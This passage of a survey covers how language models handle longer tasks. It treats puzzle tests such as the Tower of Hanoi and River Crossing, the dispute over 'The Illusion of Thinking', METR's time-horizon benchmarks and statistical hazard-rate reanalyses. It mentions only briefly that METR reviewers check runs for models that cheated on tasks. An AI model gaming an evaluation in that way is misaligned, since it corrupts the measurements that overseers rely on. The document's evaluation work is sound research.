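With the same method, GPT-5.2 failed every attempt with 15 pieces on each side but succeeded in 96% of attempts with 16, even though 16 pieces require more moves. One position that a model consistently gets wrong can therefore matter more than the number of steps. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with different positions, so votes from several models might help. They also had the models predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighboring positions. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from 0% to 76%.

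### Who solved the puzzle?

Much of the million-move solution came from people. They put the strategy in the prompt, made each move a separate step, and worked out what information the next prompt would need. Ordinary software stored the position, counted the votes and discarded suspect answers. The model applied a stated rule to one position at a time, and no move required a new skill. People supplied one of the five premises for solving longer problems, a rule that works at every size, and software handled most of the memory and error control.

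The run is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 mini itself generalizes to long problems. But it disproves the claim that a small error rate per step must ruin every long task, because a system can be far more reliable than the model inside it. Someone who only wants the task done may not care which part of the system prevents the errors.

Models could take over some of the human contribution. When the researchers did not provide a strategy, language models most often suggested the one used in the prompt. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues also had models divide multiplications of large numbers into smaller problems and vote on how to divide them, with promising results. Voting is harder for open-ended work, where two good plans may have so little in common that a program can't count them as votes for the same answer. The researchers leave open whether some important problems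 can't be divided into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to divide.

A model can also do a fairly long task while keeping track of its own progress. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computes MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a short code, through 196 tool calls that depend on earlier ones. The whole history stays in one growing transcript, and the model has to keep its place in the procedure. If no errors are corrected, succeeding half the time at 196 steps requires an accuracy of about 99.6% per step. According to Serval, the model sometimes lost track of which round it was on, which it was not writing down.

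## Puzzle tests: reasoning models on the same puzzle at growing sizes

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave language models four puzzles at growing sizes, and every model's accuracy eventually fell to almost zero. Unlike in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, the models had to choose the strategy and keep track of their progress themselves. Newspapers soon covered the Apple paper, and some readers took it as proof that such models can't reason. The models are now out of date, but the dispute over what their failures meant applies to any test that uses larger and larger versions of a problem.

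### Four puzzles

| Puzzle | Goal | Instance size | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a pile of disks to another rod | n disks | 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap two groups of pieces on a line | n pieces on each side | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river | n pairs | Grows roughly in line with n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | n blocks | Grows roughly in line with n |

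In River Crossing, an actor may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for larger ones.

In each prompt, Shojaee and colleagues stated the rules and asked for a complete list of moves, which a simulator played out. An answer was correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

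"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that reason in writing with similar models that do not: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did about as well or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, both kinds of model failed almost every time.

The size at which accuracy collapsed depended on the puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. They failed at Checkers Jumping with four pieces on each side (24 moves) and mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs (11 crossings).

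The models reasoned more as the puzzles grew, but near the size where their accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to reason less, although they were mostly well below their token limits. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its written reasoning on small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles it found correct solutions late, and on large ones it found none.

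When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping in the prompt, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers had expected following a method to be much easier than finding one. They concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and had trouble carrying out exact steps. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that even the latest reasoning models fail to reason reliably beyond the kinds of cases in their training data.

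However, the Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, while the Checkers Jumping algorithm tries each possible move in turn and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have to search. So only the Tower of Hanoi result tests whether models can follow a fixed procedure. If the models already knew this famous procedure and failed because they made mistakes carrying it out, giving it to them would not help much.

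### Long puzzles and hard puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi quickly takes more moves as disks are added, reaching 1,023 moves with ten disks, but the last move is no harder to choose than the first. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the three rods. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A player who remembers this rule and whether the smallest disk has just moved can solve the puzzle with any number of disks.

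River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 crossings, but there are 21 possible boatloads for the first crossing. Many are unsafe, and some safe ones lead nowhere, so a player without a known solution has to search. The need to search may explain why models could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves more than half the time but failed on other puzzles that needed about ten. Shojaee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the web has few examples of larger river crossings for models to learn from.

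Adding pairs to a river-crossing puzzle can make it longer without making it harder. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only puzzles that have a solution. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, but it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The larger boat allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back. Nobody is separated from their own agent, so every crossing is safe. The routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs.

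The choice of scale also affects how sudden a collapse looks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate can produce a steep fall. At 99.5% accuracy per move, a model would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. So a sharp drop is not evidence that the model has reached a size where its method stops working. But a constant error rate does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves with ten disks before its first mistake, but fewer than 50 with twelve.

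### Objections and reruns

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), attributes the collapse to the design of the tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of this short comment.

Some critics, including the programmer Simon Willison, objected that the models ran out of space to write their answers. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes ten tokens to write, so eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks. Lawsen first gave a much lower limit, having assumed that models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step, but later corrected the mistake. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. They also replied that the first wrong move came long before the end of the list, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of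 1,023 with ten. The space limit could therefore explain failures above 12 disks, but not the collapse at eight.

Lawsen also argues that models sometimes stop before they reach the limit. In someone else's rerun, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This might help explain why the models reasoned less about larger puzzles. But it doesn't explain the wrong moves the simulator found, because a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

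Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both objections by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached, so no answer had to be long. Short answers alone did not prevent the collapse, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks on, in ten attempts at each size. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled with as few as four disks, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress.

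Short answers did help when the prompt also contained the strategy. With one move per prompt, Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's error rate on the Tower of Hanoi was at most 8% at every position, with up to 12 disks. That rate would still ruin most long solutions without voting, but the model could find the right move from every position. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done worse partly because it had to continue from the middle of a solution. The simple rule depends on whether the smallest disk has just moved, which a position alone does not directly show.

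Pushkin and Abbé also tried letting models write as many moves as they could before restarting from the current position. This usually worked worse than one move per prompt, although GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger Checkers Jumping puzzles. Restarting also keeps the text short, so most models seem to benefit from one move per prompt for other reasons as well.

Another possible cause is that language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a long list gives them more chances to choose badly. Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy still collapsed. With eight disks, the model solved 18% of puzzles with randomness and none without. Random choice was therefore not the main cause, but a model that always picks its most likely token can still make occasional mistakes.

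The objection to River Crossing was correct. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the original paper counted these cases as failures. The revised paper leaves them out and notes that the models had mostly failed at three pairs anyway. But in the rerun by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two. So failing at such small sizes was a weakness of particular models, not of all reasoning models at the time.

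Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding a nearly shortest solution is easy for a computer, but no known method finds the shortest one efficiently in every case. The revised paper's prompt asks only for a sequence of moves. Lawsen's objection is reasonable, but no rerun has measured how much the wording affected the results.

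The last major objection is to making the models write out every move. Lawsen instead asked several of them for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were highly accurate, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show whether a model can reason through the steps. The program is good evidence that the model has a rule for every size, whether it worked the rule out or remembered it, but not that it can carry out the rule itself.

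Raju and Netrapalli separated the two more cleanly. They always used ten disks but asked only for the first c moves, and they numbered the disks in random order so that a memorized solution would not help. Their prompt explained how to choose the disk for each move from the position of the rightmost 1 in the move number's binary form. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, with its rightmost 1 third from the right, so move 12 uses the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. Neither the number of disks nor the rule changed, so the models must have had trouble carrying out more steps.

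### Newer models

The 2025 scores are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new planning problems and used a program to check every plan. The problems came from eight families, including a version of Blocks World with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three specialized planning programs, each limited to 30 minutes per problem, solved 234. GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 steps.

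When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, while GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the families. But on the four it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its success.

These Blocks World results are not directly comparable with the 2025 results. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up, which works for any number of blocks if the table has enough room. The version Shojaee and colleagues used has room for only three stacks, so this method does not work there.

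In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) varied several measures of problem size separately, again with unlimited table space. They raised the height of the towers from 8 to 1,000 blocks in one test and the number of blocks to collect from 4 to 220 in another. Gemini 3 Pro solved some problems with more than 100 blocks to collect. When two of these blocks were in the same tower, it succeeded about as often, at 58%, but its plans were 25–35% longer than necessary. The added dependence between blocks apparently made it use a cruder method.

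Gemini 3 Pro did not reason less on larger problems. Its successful answers used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, and its failed answers often used token counts near the top of its range. So the drop in effort that Shojaee and colleagues saw does not happen in all reasoning models. A token limit is a more likely cause of failure here. Corrêa and colleagues give a limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 47 tokens per step, a model with that limit would run out after about 1,400 steps.

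Other puzzles remained difficult for models of this generation. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro answered about 80% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. GPT-5 Pro got further than the other models on Checkers Jumping but failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Four of the six models failed at Sudoku even on the easiest level, so their Sudoku results are of little use for judging the effect of size.

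A correct algorithm with a small error rate can produce a sudden collapse, as the Tower of Hanoi calculation above shows. So a sudden collapse doesn't necessarily point to unreliable shortcuts, although Utsho and colleagues argue that it does and that a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually. Their separate counts of wrong answers and of missing or incomplete ones are more useful. Nearly half of Kimi K2's results were missing or incomplete, while almost none of GPT-5 Pro's were.

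*Openhagen Worlds* (November 2026), a benchmark in which agents run simulated experiments, for example to find a counterfeit coin, comes closer to changing length alone. Tasks at the third level are no harder at each stage than those at the second, but they are longer, and older records drop out of the text the model can see. On tasks that involve testing items in groups, a model listed as Flash succeeded 96% of the time at the second level and 6% at the third. Because the longer tasks also make it harder to keep track of earlier results, the drop does not show whether the model could have handled the extra steps with its records in view.

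The original puzzles are much less informative when a model can run code, because it only has to write and run the short program Lawsen asked for, and the computer carries out the moves. On a separate set of 84 difficult *Openhagen Worlds* tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 using Codex CLI, close to a reference solver's 79. This is a strong result for the model and its software together, but it does not show how much each contributed.

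### Telling the explanations apart

A model that fails on a large puzzle may have no rule that works at that size, or it may have one and make mistakes applying it. The test may also be at fault, if the puzzle is impossible or the answer is too long. To tell these explanations apart, testers should first check that every instance has a solution, then record where each answer first goes wrong. They can also start the model from correct positions at every size and ask for only the next move, with and without the rule in the prompt.

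| Explanation | Full answer | One move, without the rule | One move, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is too long for the test | Stops with no wrong move | Usually right | Usually right |
| The model has a rule but makes mistakes over many steps | Contains a wrong move | Usually right | Usually right |
| The model has no rule for this size | Contains a wrong move | Often wrong | Much better |

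If single moves are often wrong even when the model has the rule, the model can't apply the rule reliably, and length is not the main problem. This happened at a few positions in Checkers Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé had models write both the move and the resulting position, so their test also shows whether a model chose the wrong move or recorded the right one incorrectly.

For the Tower of Hanoi with eight to ten disks, the evidence mostly suggests that models failed because they made mistakes over many steps. They could write a correct program, their first wrong moves came well before they ran out of space, and giving them the rule in the prompt did not help. For River Crossing with three to five pairs, the models that failed probably could not search reliably for a solution. A single-move test would check this, but nobody has published one. Gemini 3 Pro's failures on large Blocks World puzzles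 may be due to its token limit, which a rerun with more tokens could test. In *Openhagen Worlds*, most of Flash's failures on the difficult tasks were wrong answers, but a token limit had cut off 27% of its decisions. Those runs would need a larger limit before anyone could blame the wrong answers on the model's reasoning.

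## Benchmarks that measure task length in human working time

Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, most useful work has no obvious instance size, so METR measures a task's length by the time skilled people need to do it. METR introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which defines a model's time horizon as the length of tasks it completes with a stated probability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

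### From timed tasks to a horizon

The paper used 170 tasks from three collections. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes SWAA as 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds. HCAST has longer tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures task length and tests models. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). METR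 runs each model six times on every task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of human time. The curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor.

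METR's first figures for GPT-5 (August 2025), which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on, were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The odds of success are therefore 4 to 1 at 25 minutes and even at 137 minutes. Getting from 25 to 137 takes about 2.45 doublings, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.57. For a task that takes people t minutes, the odds are (137/t)<sup>0.815</sup>:

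| Human time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 4.0 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2.0 | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.36 | 26% |

Both horizons come from the same curve. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explains in a January 2026 note for METR that this curve has only two adjustable numbers. Better results on very long tasks can therefore flatten it and lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

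A 50% success rate can average together tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, all six runs of a task would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5's success therefore depended heavily on the particular task, even among tasks of similar length.

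### Faster growth and too few long tasks

The March 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. For the trend over the longest period, it kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, expanded suite | Growth per year, expanded suite |
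|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth in time horizons seems to have sped up on both suites, but the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. On the expanded suite, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so doubling the human time may not always increase difficulty by the same amount.

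The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

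These checks can't rule out an error that affects only the longest tasks. The expanded suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Kwa notes that if the estimates are consistently too high or too low, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong.

This shortage of long tasks made the best models of 2026 hard to measure. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, there is little evidence of where its limit is. Small choices in the analysis also affect the estimate more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modeling mistake lowered recent models'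 horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite were that long, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

By then METR and the research organization Epoch AI had developed MirrorCode, a benchmark of longer tasks in which models rebuild existing software. In April 2026, Epoch reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks. That is far beyond the model's 12-hour horizon, perhaps because rebuilding a program suits models unusually well. The existing program determines what the new one has to do, so the model has little to decide about the goal.

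*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update and covers abilities that matter for AI research. It includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding longer tasks therefore did more than extend the old scale, because some of the new tasks also required different abilities.

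### What counts as a long task

METR wants long tasks to be coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as one long task. Searching ten million words for one fact doesn't count either, because many people could each search a part.

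This definition favors tasks in which some steps depend on earlier ones. But human time does not measure how many sequential steps a model must take. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents look up fewer things and can often write a program in one go. A task that takes a person two hours of trial and error may take a model only a few actions.

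People also spend some of the measured time getting to know the problem. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background of someone already working on the project. A model that knows a programming library from its training data can skip the hour that a person spends reading the manual. For such a task, part of the measured length is time spent learning what the model already knows.

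Longer tasks in the suite also require different skills. One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script, and the answer is clear from the file names. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* mentions an eight-hour task, which is to speed up a Python program by running parts of it on a graphics processor. The solver has to understand the program, find out what makes it slow, write a different kind of code and check that the results are still right. This task takes 9,600 times as long as the first, but it can't be done by repeating the kind of work the first requires.

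The scale becomes harder to interpret for even longer tasks. Every task in the suite is self-contained, but Kwa points out that most projects that take people months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. The suite has no tasks in which the model interacts with a person, so METR's method can't distinguish between these two cases.

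### Other kinds of work

Using the same method, METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for using a computer by looking at the screen. If human working time were what made tasks hard for AI, a model should have roughly the same horizon in every field. Kwa attributes the shorter horizons for computer use partly to poor perception, which can make a model fail even a very short task. For making coffee in the real world, Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of only about two minutes. METR did find similar exponential trends in different fields, so horizons of different lengths can still grow at similar rates.

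Even within software, task length does not always predict success. SWE-Lancer is OpenAI's collection of freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly indicate how many hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa does not know why. Price may be a poorer measure of working time than expected, or these jobs may be hard for reasons other than the time they take.

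OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also tracks how the company's agents do on its researchers' actual work. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply that doubling the length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.63, close to the 0.57 in the GPT-5 example. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Some of this difference could be due to length, if monitoring tasks are shorter.

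Horizons on real work can be much shorter than on METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks and tool errors, and nine minutes at Google. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. Experts familiar with a job may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which would reduce four hours to 24 minutes and explain most of the gap for that model. However, when Naam extends METR's trend to newer models, the resulting horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google estimate. A tenfold difference in working speed can't explain gaps that large on its own.

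Real tasks are also messier than METR's, which have clear goals that a program can check. METR found in its original paper that agents do worse on messier tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes other differences that METR's paper acknowledges. None of the tasks involve coordinating or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry heavy penalties for mistakes. An agent can therefore often try again, so a long horizon on this suite does not imply a very low error rate per step.

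People who want to give work to an AI often need more than a 50% chance of success. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a model too capable for METR's tasks to measure at the 50% level can still have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. This is a fair warning about what a 16-hour horizon means in practice, and Kwa likewise says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks. Kwa estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible by mistake, even a perfect model would score 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

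### Is this a test of length generalization?

METR's benchmark is not a strict test of length generalization. Its longer tasks are not larger instances of the shorter ones, and outsiders don't know how long the models' training tasks were. Developers can train models on any task that a program can score, including tasks like METR's, so a model that succeeds at 12-hour tasks may have trained on similar tasks of the same length. When a new model's horizon is twice as long as its predecessor's, the reason could be better generalization, longer training tasks, or new skills that have little to do with length.

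Failures are just as hard to interpret. Each task normally appears at only one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. If a model identifies the shell script but can't speed up the Python program, it may not know how to write code for graphics processors, or it may lose track of its work after many steps, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

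A few tasks come in several versions. One asks for software that matches payments across currencies and time zones, and Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* gives a human time of 23 hours 37 minutes for it. The hardest version adds the complete set of rules for time zones. If a model solved an easy version and failed this one, testers would know that it had some idea how to match payments, but not whether it failed because of the new rules or the amount of work.

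METR has also tried keeping one task fixed while varying how much effort goes into it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or $2,500. Six models, given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made none. This design avoids comparing unrelated tasks, but it doesn't isolate length either, because each improvement to a program is often harder to find than the one before.

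## Statistical reanalysis: does success fall because tasks are longer or because they are harder?

AI agents succeed less often on METR tasks that take people longer. This could be because a longer task gives an agent more chances to fail, or because the longer tasks in the suite also happen to be harder. METR published the results of its individual runs, and several researchers have reanalyzed them to find out which explanation is right.

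### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute, if it has not failed yet, is the same throughout a task. This is the same idea as constant step accuracy, with minutes of human working time in place of steps.

The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does over time, and an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the agent succeeds 25% of the time on tasks twice as long as its half-life and 6.25% of the time on tasks four times as long.

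The same formula gives the horizons for higher success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considers close enough to a third given the noise in the data. Across six agents, Ord's curves fitted about as well as METR's with one adjustable number each instead of two, though Ord did not compare the fits formally.

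We would see a constant hazard rate if a task were a long chain of subtasks, each with an independent chance of failure, and the agent had to get all of them right. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time, even if the second day is no harder than the first. On this reading, length itself causes the failures, and agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. Ord calls the good fit only indirect evidence for this explanation.

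The results for people did not fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing failed subtasks. Another possible reason is that the human results combine people of different ability.

### A hazard rate that seems to fall

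Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure, or hazard rate, changes over time. The chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)<sup>κ</sup>), where λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1.

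Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task, and that this effect is stronger in people. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no lower than smaller models'.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and gave up the constant hazard rate. Ord did so because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Ord puts the typical κ for AI agents at about 0.6.

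The value of κ makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon:

| Task length | κ = 1 (constant) | κ = 0.6 (typical AI) | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With a lower κ, success falls more slowly on long tasks, but failures are more common on short ones. So if a person and an AI had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

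METR's logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve. Hamilton found that each fit better for seven of 14 models. The curves are nearly the same in the middle of the range but differ at very high success rates. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve, so a horizon of one hour on METR's curve would be three minutes on the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons. Hamilton estimates that testers would need more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at very low failure rates.

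METR also compared several curves by fitting them to most of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. The Weibull curve, METR's curve and several others did about equally well. A version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model made the best predictions, which suggests the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each.

A few surprising failures can greatly change these slopes. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The original failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve also predicts more successes on very long tasks. Since κ describes how steeply success falls, it can be distorted in the same way.

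### Why the curve can't settle it

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show that the hazard rate falls within a task. Suppose there are two kinds of task, with constant hazard rates of 0.1 and 1 per hour. An agent gets through t hours of the easy kind with probability exp(−0.1t), and through t hours of the hard kind with probability exp(−t). If half the tasks at each length are of each kind, the success rates are:

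| Kind of task | One-hour tasks | Two-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (0.1 per hour) | 90% | 82% |
| Hard (1 per hour) | 37% | 14% |
| Both kinds together | 64% | 48% |

Someone who sees only the bottom row would calculate that the agent survives the first hour with probability 0.64 and the second with probability 0.48/0.64 = 0.75. The second hour looks safer only because the agent fails most of the hard tasks in the first, so 71% of the tasks it is still working on are easy ones. A Weibull curve through the two combined success rates has a κ of 0.71, within Hamilton's range for the best AI models, even though every task in the example has a constant risk of failure (κ = 1).

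Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Hamilton warned that task difficulty and human time are almost the same thing in METR's data. The problem also affects the comparison with people. Each AI curve describes a single model, while the human curve averages over people with different skills, which by itself would lower κ. The lower human κ is therefore weak evidence that people are better at correcting their errors.

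Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned this objection into a theorem. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

p = exp(−Z(t/s)<sup>k</sup>),

where s is a time scale, Z is the difficulty of the particular task, and k describes how the hazard rate changes within a task. As with κ, a value below 1 means a falling hazard rate and a value above 1 means a rising one. The difference is that κ describes a curve drawn through many tasks, while k describes what happens inside each one.

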